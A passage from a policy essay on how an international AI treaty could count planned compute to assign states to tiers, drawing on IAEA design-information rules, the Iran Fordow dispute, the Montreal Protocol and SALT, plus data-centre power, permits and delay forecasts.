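A state with full safeguards still has to give the IAEA design information about each new plant. Inspectors use it to work out where material could leave the process and where to put cameras and seals. The deadline for providing it is in Code 3.1 of the subsidiary arrangements, a technical document that each state agrees with the IAEA to fill in the details of its safeguards agreement.

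The original clause required the information "normally not later than 180 days before" the plant was due to receive nuclear material. This was enough time to install equipment in an ordinary power station, but it also meant a state could lawfully spend years building an enrichment plant before giving six months' notice. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret nuclear programme in Iraq, and in 1992 the Board set an earlier deadline.

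Under the modified clause, a state's duty to report a new facility begins with "the decision to construct, or to authorize construction, of a new facility", whichever comes first. The wording is from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report on Iran. The state then sends fuller information in stages, as it defines the project, designs the plant, builds it and prepares it for operation. In 2005, the IAEA Board made the same decision the point at which a state's small quantities protocol ends. Under a footnote to the IAEA's revised standard text, design information is also due at that point.

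The phrase about authorisation is useful for compute because private developers build most large clusters, whereas governments or state companies build most nuclear plants. If a foreign company decided to build in Norland, its board would make the decision to construct, perhaps in another country, and Norland's government would become involved when it approved the project. A treaty trigger that copied the phrase would therefore apply no later than when Norland issued the permit.

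It is hard for outsiders to tell when a state decided to build a facility. Satellites can photograph earthworks, but the decision to begin them may be recorded in the minutes of a closed meeting. A state can also plausibly call a project a study for a long time. The modified clause gives inspectors the most warning of any rule in the table, but it also leaves states the most room to dispute whether the decision has been made.

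### Iran and Fordow

Iran accepted the modified clause in February 2003, months after an opposition group exposed the enrichment plant Iran was building at Natanz. On 29 March 2007, days after the UN Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran told the IAEA that it was suspending the modified clause and returning to the 180-day rule.

On 21 September 2009, Iran informed the IAEA in a short letter that it was building another enrichment plant. The plant was Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France publicly revealed the site. US officials said Iran had written only because it had learned that Western intelligence knew about the plant.

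Whether Iran had broken a rule depended on which version of Code 3.1 was in force. Iran argued that it had accepted the modified version voluntarily and that its parliament had never ratified it, so the government could withdraw its acceptance. It said it had started to build Fordow in the second half of 2007, after the suspension, and that the plant would open in 2011. If these dates were right, the 180-day rule did not require notice until mid-2010 at the earliest, and Iran had reported at least nine months early.

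The IAEA replied that Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement allows changes to the subsidiary arrangements only by mutual agreement. The safeguards agreement also has no procedure for suspending a clause. The modified version was therefore still in force, and Iran should have reported the plant when it decided to build it.

Iran's dates were doubtful as well. The IAEA had satellite pictures showing construction at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. Several governments told the agency that design work on the plant had begun in 2006, when Iran still accepted the modified clause. If the decision to build was that old, Iran had been late even by its own reading of the law. But the pictures could not show when Iran had decided to put centrifuges there. Iran said that the tunnels had begun as a general-purpose shelter and that the atomic energy organisation had taken them over in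 2007.

The IAEA has the better argument on whether Iran could suspend the clause unilaterally, since an agreed deadline means little if one side can change it. It is less clear how serious the breach was. The agency's legal adviser told the Board in March 2009, before Fordow became known, that Iran's suspension was inconsistent with its obligations under the subsidiary arrangements. But he found it difficult to call this a breach of the safeguards agreement itself, because the IAEA had long accepted the 180-day rule as sufficient under that agreement. The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this weakness by putting the trigger in the main text, which parliaments ratify, rather than in a technical annex.

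The disclosure gave inspectors time. They visited Fordow in October 2009, more than two years before Iran began enriching uranium there in December 2011. Most of this warning came from intelligence services that had found the site. The reporting rule gave other governments a legal standard to hold Iran to once they knew about the site.

### The dispute in 2026

Iran agreed to apply the modified clause again under the 2015 nuclear deal, but stopped applying it on 23 February 2021. It now treats the clause as one of the deal's voluntary measures, which it stopped carrying out after the United States withdrew from the deal. According to Henderson, Iran has also claimed that only states that accept the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement on wider access, have to provide such information. The IAEA answers, as it did in 2007, that the duty comes from Iran's subsidiary arrangements, which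 the nuclear deal did not create and Iran cannot change alone.

In its report of 4 June 2026, the IAEA describes Iran as the only state with significant nuclear activities and comprehensive safeguards that does not apply the modified clause. Since 2023, Iran has publicly announced several new reactors, naming sites and the start of excavation, but has sent the agency no early design information for any of them. Inspectors have neither the drawings nor the right to visit. A treaty that moved states to a higher tier on the basis of public announcements would have had the evidence to move Iran, but it would still have needed Iran's cooperation for everything that followed.

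A new enrichment plant at Isfahan is a worse case. Iran has declared it, and inspectors planned a first visit for June 2025, but the agency cancelled the visit after Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites that month. A year later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was. It has offered to review the design documents in Tehran instead, so far without success.

Military attacks on Iran have made the legal argument harder to separate from the military one. The United States joined Israel's attacks in June 2025, and both countries struck Iran again in February 2026. Iran wrote to the IAEA that month that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and conflicted with its essential security. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States reject this in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), arguing that Iran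 can arrange inspections when it wants to, as it did at the Bushehr power station in early June. The IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not affect. It stopped all inspections in Iran after the February 2026 strikes and had returned only to Bushehr by its June report.

On 10 June the Board passed a resolution calling on Iran to provide design information for its facilities and full information on its nuclear material. The vote was 21 to three, with ten abstentions (Cakirtekin, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Iran's uranium stocks*). Iran has not complied. In September it rejected a return to routine inspections as "irrational", according to Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV (2026, *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*).

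Iran's security argument may be self-serving, but it would also apply to an AI treaty. Design information for an unfinished plant includes its location and layout, which an enemy could use to plan an attack. A state that expected its rivals to bomb or sabotage a large cluster would have a reason to report the cluster late, even if it intended to use it lawfully.

### Plants that the Montreal Protocol allowed

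The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It set each industrial country's limits as a share of what it produced and consumed in 1986. This was a problem for the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan to 1990 included new plants that had produced nothing in 1986. The negotiators wrote Article 2(6) to accommodate the Soviet Union.

The article covers plants "under construction, or contracted for, prior to 16 September 1987", the day the protocol opened for signature. A country could raise its limit by adding the output of such plants to its 1986 figure. A forward-looking trigger would instead count unfinished capacity against the country.

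The negotiators attached conditions to keep the exception small. National legislation had to provide for the plant before 1 January 1987, more than eight months before the signing, so a government could not order new plants during the final talks to get a bigger allowance. The country had to complete the plant by the end of 1990 and notify the treaty's secretariat by the time it added the production. The added production could not push the country's yearly consumption above 0.5 kg per person, which for the Soviet Union's roughly 280 million people meant a ceiling of about 140,000 tonnes, weighted by the damage each chemical does.

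Drafters could use the first two conditions for compute. A contract and a law both carry dates, and other governments can ask to see them, so they are better evidence than a claim about when somebody decided. The completion deadline deals with projects that never get built. A tiered treaty could likewise stop counting a planned cluster that the developer has not finished by a fixed date.

### Submarines in the yard

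SALT I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 26 May 1972, included an interim agreement that froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. Article III limited missile submarines and their launchers to those "operational and under construction on the date of signature", so a submarine still being built counted the same as one in service.

This made no difference to the United States, because it had 41 missile submarines with 656 launchers and was building no more. The Soviet Union was building quickly, and a protocol to the agreement set its starting figure at 740 launchers on nuclear-powered submarines, including those under construction. It could go up to 950 only by retiring older launchers in exchange.

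The two sides bargained hard over the figure of 740. Moscow claimed to have more submarines under construction than American intelligence had counted, and the text did not define when construction begins. Neither side had to declare its unfinished submarines individually. Each relied on its own satellites, but Soviet yards assembled submarines in covered halls. The agreement banned deliberate concealment but did not require either side to change its existing construction practices, so the halls could stay covered.

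For land-based missiles, the agreement instead prohibited the two countries from starting construction of new fixed launchers after 1 July 1972. This rule was easier to check because satellites could see the excavation for a missile silo. A new data centre on open ground is just as easy to see, but a warehouse being fitted out with chips is hard to see, like a submarine being built in a covered hall.

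In SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, the negotiators abandoned early construction as the trigger for counting submarine launchers. Launchers on a new boat would count once it had begun sea trials, which were easy to observe and left little to argue about but gave much less warning. The lost warning mattered less for a submarine, because a rival could already see it and it would carry only a small part of the Soviet arsenal. It would matter more for a new cluster, because a single one could multiply a country's compute, as Norland's would.

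Under both SALT I and the Montreal Protocol, a government gained by claiming that more was under construction, because unfinished capacity raised what it could keep or produce. A compute tier would instead give governments a reason to understate their plans. Norland would want to describe its new site as a study, or as several small projects, for as long as possible, and the other parties would have to prove otherwise. Iran had the same incentive over Fordow, and the dispute about when it decided to build the facility was never settled.

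## Defining the planned compute that counts

A government has less room to understate its plans if the treaty defines exactly which unbuilt compute counts. A basic clause might read:

> A state's counted compute is the peak capacity of all AI chips operating on its territory, plus the peak capacity that is more likely than not to start operating there within the next 18 months.

Small changes to this wording could put a state in a different tier. "Peak capacity", for example, does not depend on how heavily the chips are used. Epoch AI finds that data centres typically draw 60–80% of the power they have capacity for, because of idle time and maintenance. If the treaty counted average use, a state could lower its total by leaving chips idle, then switch them back on at any time.

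A threshold in FLOP/s also needs a rule for rating chips. Nvidia's data sheets normally quote speeds "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* halves these figures, because most work doesn't benefit from the mode. The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic changes the rating by another factor of about two, so two governments could read the same data sheet and give the chip ratings that differ about fourfold.

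Drafters could weight each project by its chance of completion instead of asking what is "more likely than not". Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that only about a quarter of the power planned at proposed sites above 100 MW will go into active use. At that weight, Norland's planned 200,000 chips would count as 50,000. Adding its existing 30,000 would bring the total to 80,000, below the threshold of 100,000. But Norland is unlikely to end up with 80,000 chips. If the company builds even half the site, Norland will have 130,000, and if it builds nothing, 30,000. Weighting works better for a country with dozens of projects, where the errors partly cancel, than for a country with one.

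### The forecast horizon

The clause's 18-month forecast horizon limits how much lead time a trigger can give, because a cluster due to open in two years will not count for another six months. If the parties need 18 months for new duties, detection and response, this horizon leaves no margin. Epoch AI expects its opening dates for most sites it tracks to be within six months of the true date about 80% of the time, and it is less sure of future dates than past ones. A 24-month horizon would allow for a six-month error.

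The choice of horizon can change the count a great deal. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates that the site has 446,000 H100-equivalents in operation, and will have 889,000 in February 2027 and 4,528,000 on 13 May 2028. On 1 December 2026, a 12-month horizon gives a count of 889,000, and an 18-month horizon gives 4,528,000. On 1 November 2026, the 18-month horizon would also give 889,000, because it would end 12 days before the last nine buildings are due to open.

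The May 2028 date is an estimate that assumes the nine buildings take two years from the earthworks, and it could easily slip by a few weeks. Once a phase is counted, the treaty should therefore keep counting it until the developer cancels it or delays it substantially. Otherwise a state could move up and down between tiers each time someone revised a construction schedule.

Forecasts are also less reliable over longer horizons. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted in November 2025 that Fairwater would be complete by September 2027, with about 5 million H100-equivalents. A 24-month horizon would have counted all of them. The current forecast for November 2027 is 889,000, less than a fifth as many, partly because Microsoft changed the site's design during construction. The same article forecast 1.4 million for Colossus 2 in 2026, and the site now has about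 1.475 million. Two cases don't establish an error rate, but the inaccurate forecast was for a date almost two years away, while the accurate one was for the following year.

Epoch AI includes only projects that have started construction and have a significant chance of completion, so its projections mostly reach two to three years ahead. For compute planned further ahead, a treaty would have to rely largely on announcements.

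### From megawatts to compute

Permits usually describe a site's power supply, since local authorities regulate such things as generators and their exhaust. To convert power to compute, Epoch AI uses these formulas:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

IT power is the power for the computing equipment, excluding cooling and lighting. Server overhead covers the parts of an AI server other than the AI chips, such as memory and ordinary processors. IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers.

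A site with 100 MW of IT power can hold about 69,000 H100s, since each chip and its share of the server draw about 1.275 kW, or 1.45 kW after multiplying by 1.14. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates 1,019,000 H100-equivalents at 824 MW for a site with Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips. At that ratio, 100 MW supports about 124,000 H100-equivalents. Under a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a permit for 100 MW would therefore put a state in the upper tier if the site used the newer chips, but not if it used H100s.

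Other chips widen the range further. These ratios come from the site estimates in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, together with the figures already given:

| Site | Chips | H100-equivalents per 100 MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Wuhu, China | Huawei Ascend and Nvidia H20 | 27,000 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | Huawei Ascend | 48,000 |
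| Calculated example | Nvidia H100 | 69,000 |
| New Carlisle, US | Amazon Trainium | 79,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, US | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 124,000 |
| Lake Mariner, US | Google TPU v7 | 140,000 |
| Meta Hyperion, US | Forecast for 2028 | 254,000 |

A figure in megawatts can be ambiguous because total facility power includes cooling as well as IT power. Epoch AI assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times for others. If Norland's permit allows 100 MW of facility power, a site with Abilene's chips could hold about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the first ratio, which is above the threshold, or 88,000 at the second, which is below it.

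Developers sometimes report IT power and sometimes total power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) notes that the developer of a site in Shackelford County, Texas, gives its capacity as 1.4 GW of IT power, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 GW of total power. Backup generator capacity is also an imperfect guide to a site's power, because the generators at some large sites can carry much less than the full load. A treaty that uses megawatts should therefore specify IT power and require the developer to state it.

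### Counting chips before anyone has chosen them

Drafters could avoid converting power to compute by setting the threshold in megawatts. Outsiders can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment and substations, and Epoch AI says its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. But a megawatt threshold would count a megawatt at Wuhu the same as one at Hyperion, although Hyperion should have more than nine times the compute per megawatt. Countries without access to the best chips would move to the higher tier with far less compute than others, and would have good reason to object.

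Another option is to assume that every planned site will use the most efficient chip available when it opens. This is cautious in the same way as the IAEA's conversion times, and a developer can't lower the count by keeping its chip order secret. But it would greatly overcount some states' planned compute. Epoch AI expects Horinger to have 351 MW and 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. At Hyperion's ratio of compute to power, the same 351 MW would count as about 890,000 H100-equivalents.

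The most accurate count would come from having the developer or host state declare the most compute that the site will hold, with anything more being a breach. But a site with spare power can exceed its declared maximum quickly. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering racks of chips in June 2025, and by late September the first building was in full operation with about 127,000 H100-equivalents. If Norland declared 60,000 for a hall with that much power, the other parties might have three months to notice the extra chips and respond.

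A combination works better than any of these alone. The treaty could convert planned IT power to compute using the best available chip's ratio of compute to power, and accept a lower declared maximum if the state lets inspectors count the chips as they arrive. A state that can't buy the best chips could then show this and avoid the overcount. The treaty body would have to update the ratio regularly, because AI hardware's energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

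Inspection would also protect states from changes in outside estimates. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents because it had revised its view of which chips were inside. Its power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 MW. A treaty that relied on such estimates could move a state between tiers when nothing at the site had changed.

### Phased campuses and chip upgrades

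Developers of phased campuses often announce the final size first. Meta says its Hyperion cluster in Louisiana will have 5 GW of capacity. Epoch AI projects 1,632 MW of IT power in January 2028 and has found no concrete evidence that the site will reach 5 GW. Counting the whole plan would credit the United States with buildings that may never exist, but counting only operating capacity would give no warning of expansion.

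The size of a loan is a poor measure of compute, which makes it hard to define planned compute as the phase for which a developer has raised money. The Next Web's *Meta's $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* reports a $27 billion financing deal for a campus expected to cost more than $200 billion. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, $27 billion would pay for about 0.7 GW. If the money covers only land, buildings and power supply, at $12 billion per gigawatt, it would be enough for 2.25 GW. A rich company can also pay for later phases from its own cash.

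A simpler rule is to give each phase its own opening date and count the phase once that date falls within the horizon. Abilene's first building took about 16 months from land clearing to full operation, so with an 18-month horizon it would have entered the count about two months before clearing began. A developer could shorten this warning by building the empty halls and power supply for several phases at once and adding chips later. To prevent that, the treaty could count every phase that has a finished building and a power supply, whatever opening date the developer gives.

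Replacing chips can add compute without any construction. If Norland's existing 30,000 chips are H100s, they draw about 44 MW of IT power. That power would support about 54,000 H100-equivalents with Abilene's chips, or about 111,000 with the mix that Epoch AI expects at Hyperion, which would take Norland over the threshold. Older halls may need new cooling first, and their owners would have to buy the chips, so there would still be some warning. But the treaty would have to count planned replacements as new capacity, because rules that cover only new sites would miss them.

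### A single site or the national total

Norland's treaty counts all the chips in a country. A treaty could instead apply the threshold to each site, which would better reflect the danger of a fast training run. Ten separate clusters of 20,000 H100-equivalents can't finish a large run as quickly as one cluster of 200,000, unless a fast network joins them. Large sites are also easier to find, so a national total would depend more on honest declarations than a per-site threshold would. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, and warns that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount.

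Developers can avoid a single-site threshold by splitting projects. The company in Norland could build three sites of about 67,000 chips each and keep every site below the 100,000-chip threshold. Epoch AI's 10 km rule of thumb for grouping buildings would not stop this if the sites were 15 km apart.

OpenAI's seven US Stargate sites show how much the rule for combining sites matters. According to Epoch AI, all seven will serve OpenAI, while Oracle will own the chips at five and SoftBank at two. The sites would count as seven projects under a rule based on distance, two under a rule based on ownership, and a single project of more than 9 GW under a rule based on use. OpenAI also dropped a planned expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft took over the neighbouring 900 MW site with the same developer, so different companies own and use the chips at the two sites.

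Distance between sites matters less if networks can join them for training. Epoch AI says developers have demonstrated this across several campuses, though not at the largest scale. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists that site under a project called "Microsoft AI WAN" (wide-area network), and the Wisconsin site has the same label. Neither listing proves that Microsoft trains one model across both sites.

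A national total removes the benefit of splitting a project within one country, so it is the safer main test for a state's tier. The treaty could add a single-site test with a lower threshold, to catch a country with a modest total concentrated at one site. But a company could still split its chips between countries. If it placed 60,000 in Norland and 60,000 in a neighbour that had none, Norland would have 90,000 and the neighbour 60,000, both below the threshold of 100,000. The single-site test would also miss them if the company spread them over small enough sites. To catch this, the treaty would have to count compute by who owns or uses it.

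### Host, owner or user

The Start Campus site at Sines in Portugal could involve three states, because Nscale, a British company, owns the chips and Microsoft, an American company, uses them. Epoch AI expects the site to grow from about 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026 to 470,000 in September 2027.

The case for counting planned foreign-owned data centres in Portugal towards its total is practical. Only the host state can admit inspectors to its territory, and it can refuse permits or cut off the power if the operator breaks the rules. Outsiders can also establish where a site is more easily than who owns it. The objection is that a site's location should be separated from its use, as it is in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Portugal may gain jobs and tax revenue from the sites but no ability to train models, and counting them might lead it to turn away foreign investment to avoid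 the upper tier.

Counting the chips towards Britain would place the duties with the government that can regulate their owner. The owner chooses its customers and may be able to move the chips to another country. But ownership is often unclear, and companies could change it by creating a subsidiary elsewhere. Epoch AI recently changed the listed chip owner of one Chinese site from VNET to ByteDance and marked the new entry "speculative". Its June data list neither an owner nor a user for DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, which Epoch expected to reach about 490,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026.

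Counting the chips at Sines towards the United States would assign them to the state that gains the capability, since an American company could use them to train a model. It would also discourage states from staying in the lower tier by renting chips abroad. But the contracts for a site are often secret and can change faster than a treaty can be updated, and one site may have several users (Epoch AI lists three for Colossus 2). The United States would already be in the upper tier, so the extra compute would not change its status. Nobody would gain a right to inspect Sines unless American duties under the treaty covered sites that American companies use abroad.

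The host state should therefore graduate, because inspection is impossible without it. The user's state should also count compute that its companies rent abroad under long contracts, even though some chips would then appear in two national totals. This double counting is acceptable because the totals serve separate purposes and aren't meant to be added into a count of the world's chips. Portugal's total determines where inspectors need access, while the total for the user's state shows how much compute its companies could direct. Portugal would also have less reason to refuse the project if its upper-tier duties covered only the site itself and Nscale and Microsoft paid for them.

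### How a threshold ages

In September 2024, Colossus 1 set a world record with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 now has almost 15 times as many. Epoch AI estimates that the record has doubled every seven months, which is growth of 3.3 times a year, but it had only ten past records. When it simulated errors in the data, 90% of the growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. At the central rate, a threshold set at half the size of today's largest site would be 15% of the size of the largest site a year later and less than 5% two years later.

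Growth will probably not be that smooth. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, then a return to the trend around the end of that year. A threshold in megawatts would become outdated more slowly than one in compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the record site's power doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3 times a year. A 40% yearly gain in efficiency would roughly explain the difference between this rate and the growth in compute.

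A threshold set relative to the largest site would rise as that site grew. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses this kind of rule to select systems, including those with at least 1% of the leader's performance. A treaty might use 10%, which is now about 147,500 H100-equivalents. This would keep the upper tier small, so inspectors could concentrate on the states closest to the frontier.

A relative threshold for planned compute requires a forecast of the record as well as of the state's own compute. Norland would have 230,000 chips when its site opens in two years, well above 10% of today's record. But Epoch AI expects Fairwater Wisconsin to have 4,528,000 H100-equivalents by then, and 10% of that is about 453,000. Norland would graduate if the treaty used today's record but not if it used the forecast. If the treaty used the forecast, a delay in Wisconsin could change Norland's tier.

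A relative threshold also rises when a leading state builds a larger site, even though the clusters below it are no less dangerous. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents trains just as fast after a larger one is built elsewhere, and better algorithms make its training runs more useful each year. If the tier is meant to prevent dangerous training, an absolute threshold is the better choice, even if it covers more states over time. The parties could still use a state's distance from the frontier to decide how often inspectors visit.

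## Which construction milestone to use

The basic clause counts planned capacity once it is more likely than not to start operating within the horizon. Governments could dispute that probability for every site, so the treaty needs a dated event that determines when capacity counts. One useful way to compare possible events is by how much money the developer has committed by the time each occurs.

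Norland's new site would need about 160 MW of IT power if its chips were as efficient as those at Stargate Abilene. The whole site would cost about $6 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimates of cost per gigawatt. About $1.9 billion of that would pay for land, buildings and power supply, and the rest for computing equipment.

| Milestone | Evidence | Warning before first operation | Spent or pledged at Norland's site | Chance of completion |
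|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Press release | Whatever the company claims | Possibly nothing | A quarter to a half of capacity, on most forecasts |
| Permit | Official record | Usually more than a year | Land and applications | Probably better, but no firm figure |
| Groundbreaking | Satellite images | 4 to 16 months in known cases | The first part of $1.9 billion | High, though many sites open late |
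| Power connection | Utility's approval, or generators on site | Years from a request, much less from final approval | From $100,000 for a request to $240 million in security | Low for requests |
| Finished shell | Images of a roof | About 5 months | Most of $1.9 billion | Probably the highest |

The last column is the weakest because the firms that track data centres publish forecasts for whole pipelines but seldom publish what happened to the projects that passed a given milestone.

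### What an announcement is worth

A company can announce a cluster before it has land, power or a customer. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) give several American examples in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images show no work there. APR Energy announced a 400 MW campus in Texas while it was still looking for developers and customers. SemiAnalysis finds that a data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery.

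Forecasters differ on how much announced capacity will open. Uptime Institute's figure for large proposed sites was about a quarter. In October 2026, analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, considered about 35% of the US pipeline credible, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs*. The consultancy Rystad Energy expects 121 GW, or 40%, of the 300 GW that developers have announced in the United States for 2027 to 2030, according to its *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026).

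The share depends heavily on the opening date. Rystad Energy expects only 49 GW of the 191 GW due in 2029 and 2030, about a quarter. That leaves 72 GW of the 109 GW due in 2027 and 2028, or two-thirds. An 18-month horizon would therefore exclude many of the doubtful projects by itself. But developers have already started to build about half of the nearer capacity. If all of that opens by the end of 2028, the forecast implies that only about a third of the rest will. On these figures, a site that has only been announced fails the "more likely than not" test even if its opening date is close.

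Latitude Media (2026) reports that developers often announce several projects in parallel and go ahead with those that can get permits and power fastest. If a company were choosing between Norland and its neighbour, a rule based on announcements could move both states to the upper tier for a single cluster. Amazon, Meta and the partners in Stargate do not share their construction timelines, and such a rule would give more companies, and their host governments, a reason to keep quiet about their plans.

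### The 2026 dispute over delays

The most widely repeated figures on late projects come from Sightline Climate, a firm that tracks energy infrastructure. In February 2026, its *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) counted about 140 large data centre projects worldwide that were due to open that year, with a total capacity of at least 16 GW. About 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no sign of construction, although large data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build. Wang expected 30–50% of the 16 GW not to open that year.

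These numbers are hard to reconcile. If the 11 GW needed at least 12 months, nearly 70% of the capacity would be late. Sightline seems to have expected some very fast builds or allowed for construction it had not seen.

In April, Bloomberg used the American part of Sightline's data, about 12 GW due and 5 GW under construction, and other outlets soon wrote that half of all data centres were "cancelled". Knuhtsen and colleagues argued in reply in June that Sightline's list overweights big, publicised projects from inexperienced developers, which are the most likely to slip. They also think its construction count is far too low, because they count more than 5 GW under construction by the two largest cloud companies alone. Over the previous six months, SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026 had moved by about 1% for North American sites that the big cloud companies build for themselves,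 and by less than 5% for sites that other developers build to lease.

The two firms measure slippage against different totals. Sightline counts every project that developers have scheduled for 2026, while SemiAnalysis first removes speculative projects or moves them to 2028 or later. Half of Sightline's total could therefore slip without changing SemiAnalysis's forecast. If a treaty moved states to a higher tier when projects were announced, it would count the same projects as Sightline and have a similar failure rate. Waiting for construction would bring that rate closer to SemiAnalysis's.

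A stable forecast can still be wrong. SemiAnalysis claims to have correctly predicted that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. But in June, with the year half over, the prediction matched only CoreWeave's own target, not an actual result.

Both firms sell the kind of data they are arguing about. Sightline Climate (2026) names the energy companies EDF and NextEra among its clients, and SemiAnalysis sells its data centre model to investors and technology companies. The two firms agree that free announcements are unreliable, and each gains customers when people distrust them. In June Sightline renamed itself Currence and launched a data centre product. Its newsletter, CTVC, said in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* that roughly half of announced US capacity would never get built.

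Accounts of Sightline's 2025 data also differ. Latitude Media reports that 26% of the 110 projects due that year were late, while Wang writes that 26% of expected capacity was delayed. Both can be true only if the late projects were, on average, the same size as the rest. A further 10% of projects changed their opening dates without much notice.

No one can say how much of the 16 GW opened until the year ends. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) covered Currence's outlook in July but still gave February's figure of 5 GW under construction, so some of the later evidence is older than its date suggests. Network World's *North American data center vacancy holds at just 1%* reports that the property firm JLL counted more than 66 GW under construction in North America in the middle of the year. That doesn't refute Sightline's 5 GW, which covers only projects due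 in 2026, because many of the projects JLL counted will open later.

### Delay, cancellation and shrinkage

A treaty has to distinguish late projects from abandoned ones, which the headlines mixed together. If a cluster opens late, its host state enters the upper tier too early but qualifies once the cluster opens. If the developer cancels the cluster, the host should never have entered that tier. If the developer builds a smaller cluster, the host belongs there only if its compute still reaches the threshold.

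The Nebius campus in New Jersey fell behind schedule. In March 2025 its developer, DataOne, promised 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. Some suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took far longer than building the shell. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate from satellite images that about 25 MW was running in mid-December, and the full 50 MW in January or February 2026. An observer who checked the site at the end of 2025 might have concluded that the project had shrunk by three-quarters.

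Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico faces a longer delay and may not be completed. It was publicly scheduled to start operating in late 2026, powered by its own gas turbines. State regulators found that the turbines could emit far more than the applications allowed for, so Oracle switched to fuel cells in April. The fuel cells still need gas from a new pipeline, but the state refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and the pipeline now faces a full federal review. SemiAnalysis expects first power in 2029. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) reported in October that Oracle had issued a force majeure notice to protect itself financially if the project was late or failed.

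Sightline's February database listed only nine cancelled projects. But *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Sightline's analyst described a delay as often the clearest public sign that a project is dead, so some of the late projects may never open. Cancellations have also become more common. *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (Random Lengths News, 2026), citing the news service Heatmap, reports that developers cancelled at least $260 billion of American projects after sustained local opposition in the first nine months of 2026, half of it in the last three. About half of the projects that met opposition during the year were cancelled.

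Planned compute at Abilene shrank when Oracle and OpenAI dropped an expansion there. The expansion would have taken the campus from 1.2 GW to 2.0 GW, according to ProLift's *Tech companies need more data centers*. Microsoft took over the neighbouring site, so OpenAI's planned compute fell by more than the host country's. A treaty that counts compute by host country should therefore keep a site in the count when one customer replaces another.

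### Permits

A permit has a date, an issuing authority and usually some indication of the site's size, and outsiders can often read it. Latitude Media says it usually takes more than a year to get from permits to power. Rystad Energy says that only 16% of the planned capacity it expects still needs approval. Most of that capacity has therefore passed this milestone, although the figure doesn't give a completion rate for permitted projects.

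A permit application is much weaker evidence. Amazon paid $427 million in 2026 for a university campus in Ashburn, Virginia, about four times its assessed value, and in July filed a site plan for four data centre buildings. In October, after residents objected, it agreed never to build data centres there, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. The project failed even though Amazon was rich and experienced and already owned the land.

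Most large sites need several permits, and developers may get them in an unexpected order. The developer Cloudburst broke ground near San Marcos, Texas, in November 2025 and got county approval for its project of more than $10 billion five months later. Project Jupiter needed air permits for its turbines, then a pipeline approval and a route across state land. A developer may get approval to build a site long before it gets approval to run it, so a permit trigger should require both.

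Permit dates also depend on politics. Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, had the state's environmental agency stop issuing data centre permits in September 2026, and the agency resumed normal reviews in mid-November. The first permit after the freeze appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new pause after she takes office on 19 January. Rystad Energy estimates that a pause until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW, most of which would still open by the end of 2030.

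Some Texas developers now have a reason to apply early for the stormwater permits that would let them clear land before a new pause. For a while, a permit or a cleared field in Texas may show only that a developer wants the option to build. A treaty would give the opposite incentive to a government that wanted to stay in the lower tier. It could let work begin under a partial approval while withholding the permit that would move it to the higher tier.

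### Power connections and the Texas queue

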